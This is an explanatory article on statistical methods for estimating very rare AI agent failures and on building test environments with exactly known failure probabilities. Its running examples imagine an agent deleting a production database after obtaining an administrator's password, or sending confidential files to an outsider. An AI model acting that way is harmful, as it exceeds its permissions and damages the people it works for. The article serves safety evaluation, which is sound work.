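# Validating rare-failure estimates for AI agents against known ground truth

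## Rare agent failures, naive Monte Carlo and multilevel splitting

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's database, that works through a task over many steps with little human supervision. Agents sometimes do serious harm. One might delete a database it had no reason to touch, or send private files to an outsider. Developers train agents to avoid such failures, and as the training succeeds, the failures become too rare to count by running the agent repeatedly. Rare-failure estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of these failures with far fewer runs. The methods are older than language models and come from fields such as engineering, finance and chemistry. According to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), the two main alternatives to plain simulation are importance sampling and multilevel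 splitting. Both now have versions for language models. Validating an estimate from one of these methods means comparing it with an answer obtained another way.

Very small failure probabilities matter because agents run so often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, imagine more than a billion users running agents continuously. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run would still happen regularly.

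### What the failure probability refers to

A trajectory is a complete run of an agent on a task, with all its actions and the environment's responses. A failure event is a yes-or-no property of a trajectory. The evaluator fixes this property in advance, along with a judge (a program, a person or another model) that decides whether a trajectory has it. Yang and colleagues' example is whether an agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. The failure probability p is the chance that a trajectory drawn from a stated distribution of tasks and model randomness contains the failure.

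The definition of p includes the stated distribution, which researchers choose differently. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw, so the same task can produce different trajectories. Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and average over this randomness alone. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) mostly do the same in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, whose running example is a single coding prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead make the model always choose its most probable next token, so that the prompt determines the response, and average over an artificial distribution of prompts. They warn that the resulting probabilities depend on both the model and the prompt distribution, and do not estimate how often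 the behaviour occurs in real use. To get closer to real use, the method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) has a new model regenerate the last response in recent user conversations, so p covers both the mix of conversations and the model's randomness.

The failure probability p can differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether it is measured on one fixed task or averaged over many. Suppose an agent fails 1 time in 100 on one task in every 10,000 and never on the rest. Averaged over tasks, p is 10⁻⁶, but on a single task it is 10⁻² or, far more likely, zero.

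The unit of measurement also matters, since OpenAI gives its detection limit per message, while one agent trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. Even when the failure probability p per trajectory is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with use. Over n independent trajectories it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 63% for p = 10⁻⁶ and a million trajectories.

### Counting failures

Naive Monte Carlo is the obvious method: run the agent n times independently and report the fraction of runs that fail. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise equals p. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error,

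√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. Getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 10⁸ runs at p = 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹. At ten cents per trajectory, those runs would cost ten million and ten billion dollars. Accepting a 50% error cuts the number of runs by a factor of 25, which still leaves four million at p = 10⁻⁶.

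At higher rates counting works well. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the system card (a developer's safety report) for OpenAI's o1 model, where a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 cases, and so a relative error near 8%. Below some rate the method gives out. OpenAI puts the limit of its deployment simulations at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and calls a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations unlikely to turn up in a million-sample run. (The chance is just under 10%.)

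Evaluators often see no failures at all. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs of either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contained no insecure comparison, which was not enough to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Finding out took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

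An evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can still put an upper limit on the true failure probability p. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 2,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.0015, or about 1 in 667. A limit of 10⁻⁶ requires three million clean runs, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion. For an error rate α, the constant 3 is replaced by ln(1/α), which is about 3.7 at 97.5% confidence.

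The limit applies to the kind of run the evaluator made. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluations that split a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and record only failures to progress. These failures are reassuring because the task is dangerous. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%. Under the paper's model, the record supports this for up to 169 attempts if every setback returns the agent to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

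### Splitting with fixed levels

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. It needs a progress score, which physicists call a reaction coordinate. This is a number computed during a trajectory that is meant to rise as the agent nears failure. For example, if the failure is a maintenance agent deleting a production database, the score might be 1 once the agent has opened files outside its assigned directory, 2 once it has found an administrator's password, 3 once it has logged in with that password, and 4 when it deletes the data.

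With levels that the evaluator sets in advance, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the agent N times from the start. Whenever a run first reaches level 1, save a checkpoint: everything needed to resume from that moment. Record the fraction of runs that got there.
2. Start N new runs, each from a checkpoint chosen at random among those saved, and let each continue with fresh randomness. Save a checkpoint when a run first reaches level 2, and record the fraction again.
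3. Repeat for each further level, the last of which is the failure itself.
4. Multiply the fractions.

Suppose N is 1,000 and 50 runs reach level 1. Of the 1,000 copies started from those 50 checkpoints, 30 reach level 2. Of the next 1,000, 40 log in, and of the last 1,000, 10 delete the database. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 6 × 10⁻⁷. This takes 4,000 runs, 3,000 of which start from checkpoints. At that failure probability, 4,000 ordinary runs would contain 0.0024 failures on average.

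The multiplication follows from the chain rule of probability. A run that fails has crossed every level, so p equals the probability of reaching level 1, times the probability of reaching level 2 given level 1, and so on. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) uses the same product for failures in communication networks.

Each fraction estimates the right conditional probability only because the copies start from saved checkpoints of situations the agent itself got into, in roughly the proportions in which they arise. In milestone evaluations, an evaluator writes the starting states by hand. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that success rates from these prepared states are at least as high as those from the states that arise in deployment, and they note that the evaluation does not test this assumption.

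Some trajectories may skip levels. For example, the maintenance agent might already have permission to delete the database and never need a password. If failure always gets the top score, such a run counts as crossing every level at once, and the estimate stays correct on average. But most repetitions of the procedure will never sample this kind of hidden route, which is a path to failure that the progress score does not favour.

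Copying a run of an agent means saving the model's context (the text it has read and written so far) and the state of the environment it is acting on. Developers already do this for other purposes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Their developers save the workspace and the agent's context whenever an attempt passes a milestone, then restore them to explore the next stage and collect successful demonstrations for training. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) branches simulated customer conversations from saved states to find failures triggered by rare user behaviour. To get a failure probability from either procedure, the evaluator must also choose which states to copy by a rule that keeps the proportions, and must record the fractions. Live services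 are harder to copy, because nobody can restore a website or an email server to its earlier state. A simulated environment avoids this problem, and in its agent experiments OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses.

Suppose a failure has probability p = 10⁻⁶ and splitting uses six levels, each passed by one run in ten. With N independent runs at each level, the squared relative errors would add up to 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 54/N. A 10% relative error would then require N = 5,400, or 32,400 runs in all, compared with 10⁸ for naive Monte Carlo. In practice, copied runs share their early history, so the true error is usually larger.

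### Letting the scores set the levels

Nobody knows in advance which levels one run in ten will pass. If a level is too high, no run reaches it and the estimate is zero. If the levels are too close together, the evaluator pays for stages that teach little. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, note that for a given number of levels the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. Adaptive splitting brings this about, up to chance, by setting the levels during the run from the scores observed:

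1. Run N trajectories to the end. These are the particles. Give each one the highest score it reached at any point.
2. Sort the particles by that number and discard the k lowest. The highest score among the discarded ones becomes the current level.
3. Replace each discarded particle with a branch from a survivor. Pick a survivor at random, go back to the moment when it first passed the current level, and run the agent on from there with fresh randomness until the trajectory ends.
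4. Multiply the running estimate by 1 − k/N, the fraction of particles that survived.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the kth lowest particle has itself reached the failure score. Then multiply by the fraction of particles that have failed.

After J rounds, the estimate is (1 − k/N)ᴶ times that last fraction. With N = 1,000 and k = 100, each round contributes a factor of 0.9, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about 131 rounds, or about 13,000 replacement branches in addition to the first 1,000 runs. The branching in step 3 follows the birth-death mechanism in *Analysis and simulation of rare events for SPDE* (2014), where the algorithm simulates physical systems and removes the copies with the smallest maximum level.

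An agent's score often takes only a few values, so many particles tie. The analysis by Bréhier and colleagues assumes a continuous score, so ties don't occur. The usual remedy is to discard every particle at or below the current level and adjust that round's factor to match the number discarded. If all N particles tie at a score short of failure, none remain to copy and the estimate is zero.

Bréhier and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any N and k in the idealised algorithm, where each replacement is drawn independently from the exact conditional distribution. They also derived how much computation a given precision requires. The last column of the table uses the leading term of their formula for k = 1, leaves out the computation for sorting, and counts each replacement branch as one run.

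| Failure probability | Naive runs for a 10% error | Clean runs for a 95% upper limit at this value | Idealised adaptive splitting, runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 30,000 | 9,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 3 million | 20,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 3 billion | 45,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, the compute needed rises 100,000-fold for naive Monte Carlo but less than fivefold for idealised splitting. Splitting on real agents will need more compute than the last column shows, and how much more depends mostly on the progress score.

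The ideal score is the probability that the trajectory will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that this can't simply be computed, because it requires a sum over all possible continuations and its value before the first token is p itself, the quantity being estimated. A classifier that recognises a harmful finished response may be a poor substitute when the response is only half written. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that most unfinished responses look benign and score very low. With a badly chosen score, the spread of the estimates can also differ from what theory predicts, as Rolland and Simonnet found in simple physical systems in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014).

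Researchers have already applied versions of adaptive splitting to language models, though mostly to single responses. Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation, a closely related method that keeps a fixed share of the most extreme samples at each level. Their models respond deterministically, so a copied prompt would produce the same response. They instead make small random changes to the surviving prompts and keep the changed prompts that stay above the level. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often responses are extremely long for ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a small model's internal activations to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice.

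### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs an altered agent that fails more often than the original and weights each failing trajectory by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. A failing trajectory that is 10,000 times as likely under the altered agent counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Language models suit this method because they compute a probability for every token they emit, so the weight is a product of token-by-token ratios. The environment's own probabilities cancel, provided that both agents act in the same environment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model as the altered agent and needs only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of harmful output around 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues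 adjust the model's weights to build the altered version and estimate probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. The estimate is unbiased so long as the altered agent can produce every failing trajectory that the original can. But if some failures are far more likely under the original than under the altered agent, they appear rarely and carry very large weights, so most batches miss them and give estimates that are too low.

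### Confidence bounds and the missing answer

Decision-makers need to know how wrong an estimate might be. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit computed from data by a procedure meant to give correct limits with a stated frequency, such as 95%. For example, under the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 0.003 on the failure probability p. That bound is correct if the true p is 0.002 and wrong if it is 0.005, but in the second case 1,000 runs would be free of failures less than 1% of the time. When the runs include failures, the upper bound rises to the value of p at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, which is about 0.0047 for one failure in 1,000 runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same idea when they define a valid evaluator as one that wrongly certifies an unsafe agent with probability at most α, whatever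 the agent's true success rates.

Coverage is the share of repeated estimates whose interval or bound contains the true probability. For naive Monte Carlo, the binomial distribution guarantees at least 95% coverage for a 95% bound if the runs are independent and the judge is accurate. Splitting and importance sampling have no such general guarantee for the intervals people usually compute. In splitting, particles that descend from the same survivor resemble one another, and in importance sampling, a batch may contain no samples from a whole class of failures. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights cannot certify anything about failing trajectories that never appeared. An interval can therefore be narrow and far from the truth with no sign of a problem in the data.

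Evaluators cannot check a rare-failure estimate by counting failures on the agent itself, because that would take the hundred billion runs the estimator exists to avoid. Parulekar and Liu make the same point about language models in general, noting that sampling cannot supply the true probability of a rare output in a realistic deployment. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a sampler from Dorman and colleagues, which explores possible outputs by making local changes to them, on events whose probabilities they had established independently. Below about 10⁻⁵, that sampler found no instances. On a real agent with no reference value, that zero would have looked like evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore have to try these methods first on validation cases, each consisting of an environment and a failure event whose probability they know exactly or have measured in some other way.

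## Building test environments whose failure probability is known exactly

The simplest validation cases are small environments, where the evaluator can calculate the failure probability p by solving a set of equations or, sometimes, by using a textbook formula. In a larger environment, the evaluator can plant a failure and choose how often it happens. Neither approach measures how often a real language model naturally produces a behaviour. However, the model's next-token probabilities provide a very precise reference value for one narrow type of event, the appearance of a chosen token in the output.

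### A ten-step chain

The maintenance agent can be modeled as a counter that starts at 1. Each action raises the counter by one with probability 0.2 and lowers it by one with probability 0.8. If the counter reaches 10, the agent deletes the production database and the run fails. If it reaches 0, the agent finishes its work and the run ends safely. The counter is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state.

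Research on splitting usually studies problems of this kind. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a chain that lingers near one set of states, A, and rarely reaches another set, B, before returning to A, typically with probability below 10⁻⁸. In the ten-step chain, A is state 0 and B is state 10.

Let h(i) be the probability that a run now at state i will end in failure. Then h(10) = 1 and h(0) = 0, and for every state in between

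h(i) = 0.2 × h(i + 1) + 0.8 × h(i − 1).

That makes nine equations with nine unknowns, which any linear algebra program can solve. The lecture notes *Classification of chains and states* state that, for Markov chains in general, the probabilities of ever reaching a target set are the smallest non-negative solution of these one-step equations. "Smallest" is needed because a run never leaves state 0, so the equation there reduces to h(0) = h(0). Any number satisfies that equation, and the smallest non-negative choice is 0.

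For this chain the algebra is short enough to do by hand. Rearranging the equation gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = 4 × [h(i) − h(i − 1)],

so each step up adds four times as much failure probability as the step before it. Adding up the steps from state 0 gives h(i) = h(1) × (4ⁱ − 1)/3. Since h(10) must equal 1,

p = h(1) = 3/(4¹⁰ − 1) = 3/1,048,575 ≈ 2.86 × 10⁻⁶.

This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler starts with one coin and plays until they have ten or none. Lecture notes from Columbia University give a closed formula for the probability that a random walk rises by a before it falls by b. The probability is (1 − rᵇ)/(1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ), where r is the chance of a downward step divided by the chance of an upward one. Setting a = 9, b = 1 and r = 4 gives the same answer.

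The formula makes it easy to change how rare the failure is. If failure happens at state 5, p is 3/1,023, or one run in 341, which is frequent enough for an evaluator to check the environment's code against the formula by counting failures over many runs. Moving failure to state 15 lowers p to 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ with the same code.

Real agents usually have a limit on the number of actions, and the reference value has to account for it. The evaluator can compute this value by backward recursion, starting after the last permitted action, when only runs at state 10 count as failures, and applying the one-step equation repeatedly to work back to the first action. With a limit of nine actions, only a run that never steps back can fail, so p is 0.2⁹ = 5.12 × 10⁻⁷. A limit of eleven actions allows eight more paths, each with one step back, and p rises to 1.17 × 10⁻⁶. An evaluator who uses the unlimited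 answer as the reference but tests the estimator in an environment that stops after eleven actions will find an apparent error of a factor of 2.4, caused entirely by the mismatch in limits.

### Checking each level

Multilevel splitting rests on what *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) calls a telescopic product of conditional probabilities. The ten-step chain gives the exact value of each factor. A run at state i reaches state i + 1 before it reaches 0 with probability

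(4ⁱ − 1)/(4ⁱ⁺¹ − 1).

Multiplying these for i = 1 to 9 gives

3/15 × 15/63 × 63/255 × … × 262,143/1,048,575 = 3/1,048,575.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so the product is p. The first three factors are 0.2, 0.238 and 0.247, and the rest are within 0.001 of 0.25.

The evaluator can therefore check every level of a splitting run as well as the final product, which matters because errors can cancel. An estimator that is 20% too high at one level and 20% too low at another is only 4% too low overall, but it will probably do worse in an environment where the errors don't offset each other.

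The chain also provides an exact test for importance sampling. Suppose the altered agent moves up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2. Every failing run contains exactly nine more upward moves than downward ones, so the ratios for the remaining moves cancel and every failing run has the same weight, (0.2/0.8)⁹ = 4⁻⁹, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The altered agent fails in about three quarters of its runs, and 0.75 × 4⁻⁹ is 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the original agent's failure probability. If a program gives any failing run a different weight, it is computing the weights incorrectly.

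### Adding a hidden route

Now change the first action. With probability 10⁻⁵ it takes the agent straight to failure, without first raising the counter. Otherwise the run proceeds as before. The failure probability becomes

p = 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.29 × 10⁻⁵.

About 78% of failures now come through the hidden route. An estimator that misses it will give 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of 4.5. In multilevel splitting with 1,000 starting runs, the chance that any of them takes the hidden route is 1%. Higher levels can't make up for this, because their copies start from checkpoints taken after the first action.

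Importance sampling has the same problem. Suppose the altered agent swaps the chances of moving up and down but leaves the hidden route at 10⁻⁵. In 99% of batches of 1,000 runs, no run takes the hidden route, and the estimate is close to a wrong value, with a standard error of about 2%. In the other 1%, a run takes the hidden route with a weight of 1, which raises the estimate to about 0.001. The average over all batches is correct, but no single batch gives an estimate close to it.

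If altering the agent also lowers the hidden route's probability, say to 10⁻⁷, a run that takes that route has a weight of 100, and the variance is nearly 80 times that of naive Monte Carlo. According to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, it is not hard to find examples where a popular way of choosing the altered distribution does much worse than ordinary simulation.

A hidden route with probability 10⁻⁷ would add only 3.5% to p, so an estimator could miss it entirely and still pass any reasonable check. A good validation case has a hidden route that accounts for a large share of the failures but is rare enough that ordinary starting runs seldom find it.

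### Why the plain chain is too easy

In the plain chain, a run can climb only one state at a time, so every run that reaches level 5 for the first time is at state 5 and has the same probability of failing from there. It therefore doesn't matter which checkpoints the algorithm copies. A faulty program that always copies the most advanced checkpoint instead of choosing at random would still get the right answer.

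The counter is also an unrealistically good progress score, since it ranks states in exactly the order of their true probability of failure. Passing on the plain chain therefore shows little more than that an estimator's arithmetic is right. Evaluators can make the chain a harder test by adding several of the features that make agents difficult to evaluate, while still knowing the exact failure probability.

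To make runs enter a level at different states, let each action raise the counter by one with probability 0.15, raise it by two with probability 0.05, and lower it by one with probability 0.8. A run fails if the counter reaches 15 or more. Solving the linear equations gives p = 1.56 × 10⁻⁶. Some runs now enter level 5 at state 5 and others at state 6, and those that enter at state 6 are about 2.5 times as likely to fail. The faulty program that prefers advanced checkpoints will overestimate p. Real agents also often reach the same level in different states. One run might get the administrator's password by reading a configuration file and another by guessing, and the two runs probably have different chances of failing afterwards.

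**A latent trait fixed at the start.** Return to steps of one and failure at state 10, and let 1% of runs be reckless, with an upward probability of 1/3 instead of 0.2. The formula with r = 2 gives a reckless run a failure probability of 1/1,023. Overall,

p = 0.99 × 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01/1,023 ≈ 1.26 × 10⁻⁵.

Reckless runs make up 1% of the starting population but 78% of the failures. At state 5, a reckless run is about 31 times as likely to fail as a careful one, although both have the same score. With 100 particles, there is a 37% chance that none of the starting runs is reckless, and splitting cannot add any later. For an agent, the corresponding trait could be a plan that the model forms in its first few sentences and keeps, or its reading of an ambiguous instruction.

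**Delayed failure.** Suppose that in state 10 the agent has scheduled the deletion, which takes effect five actions later. At each of those actions, there is a one-in-two chance that somebody cancels it. The true p is then 2.86 × 10⁻⁶/32, or 8.94 × 10⁻⁸. The score stays at 10 throughout the wait, so it doesn't help estimate the last factor of 32. An implementation that counts reaching the top score as failure will overestimate p by a factor of 32.

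**Tied scores.** This variant keeps the plain chain but reports only the counter divided by three and rounded down, so states 3, 4 and 5 all score 1. The agent's behaviour doesn't change, so p is still 2.86 × 10⁻⁶. The chances of passing each score level are now about 1 in 21, 1 in 65 and 1 in 64, followed by a 1 in 4 chance of failure at the final step. In an adaptive algorithm with 50 particles, all 50 tie at the lowest score in about 9% of attempts.

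| Environment | Exact failure probability | Faults that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ten-step chain | 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ | Wrong multiplication or weights |
| Hidden route at the first action | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | Failures that the score doesn't anticipate |
| Steps of one or two, failure at 15 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁶ | Copying checkpoints in the wrong proportions |
| 1% reckless runs | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | Too few particles to include a rare, dangerous type |
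| Failure delayed by five actions | 8.94 × 10⁻⁸ | Treating a high score as a failure |
| Score in steps of three | 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ | Mishandled ties |

An evaluator can combine all of these in a single environment. The state then consists of the counter, the trait and the time left until the deletion, and the evaluator still has fewer than a hundred states to solve for.

The number of possible states limits this approach. An environment described by 20 independent yes-or-no facts has about a million states, which a computer can handle, but one described by 40 has about a trillion. A language model's state includes all the text so far, and Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs.

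### Planted failures

When the agent is a real language model, the evaluator can still add a failure whose probability they control. Suppose a program relays messages from the agent to its email tool. The first time the agent sends a message in a run, with probability 10⁻⁵ the program attaches a confidential file and sends the message to an outsider. If the agent sends at least one message in 60% of runs, the failure probability per run is p = 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 6 × 10⁻⁶. Only the 60% needs measuring, and 10,000 ordinary runs are enough to measure it with a relative error of 0.8%.

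The evaluator should specify when the program draws a number, because this affects p. If the program draws at every message, a run with K messages fails with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ᴷ, and p is the average of this probability over runs. This average is very close to 10⁻⁵ times the average number of messages per run, which is easy to measure.

A single draw is a poor test of splitting because it has no intermediate steps for a progress score to measure. Five successive draws, each with a 1 in 10 chance of advancing, give the same failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for an agent that always makes five calls, and the number of successes so far can serve as the score. Neither design can test importance sampling, because altering the model changes how many emails the agent sends but not the random number the program draws. The evaluator has to place the draw inside the agent, for example by replacing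 the model's chosen action with a harmful one with probability 10⁻⁵. The altered agent can then make this replacement with probability 0.1, which gives each failing run a weight of 10⁻⁴.

Planted draws that don't depend on the agent's behavior are much like the plain chain. Real failures tend to depend on context, so the probability of the planted failure should too. For example, the program could cause a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ in runs where the agent has opened files outside its assigned directory and 10⁻⁶ in all other runs. If 2% of runs belong to the first group, p is 2.98 × 10⁻⁶, and about two thirds of it comes from that 2%. The reference value is still easy to obtain, but an estimator now has to identify the dangerous runs.

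Researchers have planted errors in agent environments for other purposes, and their designs are useful here. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its environment, ToolShed, simulates an office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars, and six task templates that need two to four calls each. Eight operators turn correct calls into faulty ones, producing twelve families of errors, and the researchers verified that every pairing of operator and error type works as intended. The program executes each call for real, and no language model judges the outcome. Avoiding a model judge is very important for rare failures, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe run in 10,000 would raise about a hundred false alarms for every failure planted at a rate of 10⁻⁶.

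*Feedback That Backfires* chooses which faulty call to present, so its errors have no failure probability of their own. The same is true of *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), where each session of 50 trials contains exactly one failure, at a position set by a random seed (the starting number for a random generator). The model witnesses this failure, which is certain to happen. Reusing a seed replays a run exactly, which helps in finding bugs. To use such a design for validation, the evaluator would have to draw a new seed for every run and let it determine whether a failure happens at all. In splitting, each copy also needs a new seed, or all the copies will make the same planted draws.

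To save money, the researchers in that experiment also filled about half of each session with templated successes instead of real model output. This suits a study of how a model reacts to a failure after a long streak of successes. Evaluators should avoid it, because it would change the distribution of trajectories and therefore the failure probability of any event that depends on what the agent wrote earlier.

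Environments also have accidental failures. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports 2026 results on why web agents' attempts failed on synthetic training websites. In the unverified environments, the largest causes were tasks that nobody could complete and pages that did not update properly after an action. Once the researchers had verified the environments, such failures became rare, and most of the remaining failures were the agent's own. These failures were unfinished tasks, which are much more common than planted disasters, but accidental failures matter here too because the total failure rate is the planted rate plus whatever the agent and the environment contribute. It is safest to define the event so that only the planted mechanism can cause it, for example by having the program write a unique code to a log that the agent can't access.

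### Reference values from next-token probabilities

Planted failures test an estimator on randomness the evaluator added. Testing it on a language model's own randomness requires an event that depends on the tokens the model samples. Yang and colleagues use an event they call Token Presence, which occurs if a particular token v appears anywhere in the next L tokens the model generates. For GPT-2 Small, the prompt is "Once upon a time" and L is 10, 30 or 50. For a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, the prompt is "Tell me a story" and L is 10.

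The reference value comes from an identity based on the first appearance, or first hit, of the token. The derivation takes three steps.

1. A run contains v if and only if there is exactly one position where v appears for the first time. Let F(ℓ) be 1 if that position is ℓ, and 0 otherwise. Adding up F(ℓ) over all positions gives 1 for a run that contains v and 0 for one that doesn't.
2. Fix the text before position ℓ. If v is already in it, F(ℓ) is 0. If not, F(ℓ) is 1 with probability q(ℓ), which is the probability that the model gives to v as its next token.
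3. Replacing F(ℓ) with its average over the next draw therefore leaves the overall average unchanged. This holds at every position, so

p = E[ Σ q(ℓ) × 1(v has not appeared before ℓ) ],

where E is the average over ordinary runs of the model, the sum runs over positions 1 to L, and 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The model already computes q(ℓ) to choose its next token. Suppose the probabilities of v in a three-token output were 2 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹. Counting would give zero for this run, but the identity gives the sum of the probabilities, 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. Every run contributes a small positive number even though v almost never appears. One set of runs also covers the whole vocabulary, since the model produces a probability for every token at every position.

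Yang and colleagues used 1,024,000 runs for each combination of model and length. Their rarest event for GPT-2 Small at 50 tokens, the token "ThumbnailImage", has a reference probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ with an estimated relative standard error of 0.74%. In the same number of naive Monte Carlo runs, the token would appear 0.004 times on average. The last column of the table shows how many runs naive Monte Carlo would need for the same precision, calculated with the error formula for counting.

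| Event | Runs used | Reference probability | Relative standard error | Naive runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ThumbnailImage" within 50 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% | 4.6 trillion |
| "meio" within 10 tokens, Gemma-2 | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% | 5.3 trillion |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order within 10 tokens, GPT-2 Small | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.16% | 156 million |
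| The same three words in any order | 512,000 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.17% | 32 million |

The last two rows are compositional events, which need several tokens. Yang and colleagues call an event Ordered Sequence if the tokens must appear in a given order, with gaps allowed, and Conjunctive if they can appear in any order. The identity still holds, but a run contributes only at positions where exactly one token is still needed. At each of these positions, the estimator adds that token's probability. For an Ordered Sequence event, that token is always the last one, and the earlier ones must already have appeared in order.

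Precision falls because a run provides information about "connect" only if it first produces "the" and "was" by chance. Enough runs do this because both words are common. If the earlier targets together had a probability of 10⁻⁷, half a million runs would probably contribute nothing, and the reference value would be zero. The method can remove only one rare step, which must be the last.

### How far to trust these reference values

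The identity is exact, but the reference values are averages over a finite sample, and their stated errors are computed from the same sample. Suppose GPT-2 Small has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of drifting into a fragment of web page code, after which "ThumbnailImage" appears half of the time. That path alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁹ to p, which is more than the entire reference value, but a million runs would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Nothing suggests that this happens for the events that Yang and colleagues chose. Still, the standard error of 0.74% is itself an estimate that could be too low, so these reference values are a little less reliable than an exact solution of a Markov chain.

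Even so, these reference values are a big improvement on earlier ones. Yang and colleagues note that another importance sampling study of harmful output compared its estimates with counted values no lower than 10⁻⁴. They also keep the reference separate from the methods under test by using the next-token shortcut only for the reference. All the estimators they compare, including their own Iterative Unalignment sampler, use only whether the token appeared.

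*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tests estimators on how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Each input fully determines whether the token is the top prediction, so the only randomness is in the input and the first-hit identity has nothing to average over. Wu and Hilton include only tokens whose true probability is below 1/n, where n is the number of samples allowed. This is a sensible rule for any validation suite, because naive Monte Carlo will usually find no such events and an estimator can't pass by doing the same.

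Their evaluation also shows how a reference value can leak into the test. Some of their estimators returned zero, which makes their error measure infinite, so they adjusted each estimator's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object to this adjustment because it uses the answer the estimator is meant to find. The same problem would arise with the chains if an evaluator adjusted the levels or the score until the estimate reached 2.86 × 10⁻⁶. That match would not show that the estimator works when the true probability is unknown.

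### What token events leave out

A token event is much simpler than an agent failure. Yang and colleagues' outputs are at most 50 tokens long and involve no tools, responsive environment or task. They say the computation needed to measure the spread of estimates over hundreds of events limited them to small models and short outputs. They chose tokens as stand-ins for rare events in general and don't claim that the individual tokens have any safety meaning.

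Many of the rarest events also lack the structure of a real failure. Four of the ten rarest GPT-2 Small tokens at length 10 have reference probabilities between 1.410 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.413 × 10⁻⁹. One of them, "RandomRedditor", rises to 3.42 × 10⁻⁹ at length 30 and 5.42 × 10⁻⁹ at length 50. The model seems to give a tiny minimum probability at almost every position to tokens it practically never writes. Such an event is a single unlucky draw that could happen at any moment, whereas an agent that deletes a database has usually done several things first that made the deletion possible.

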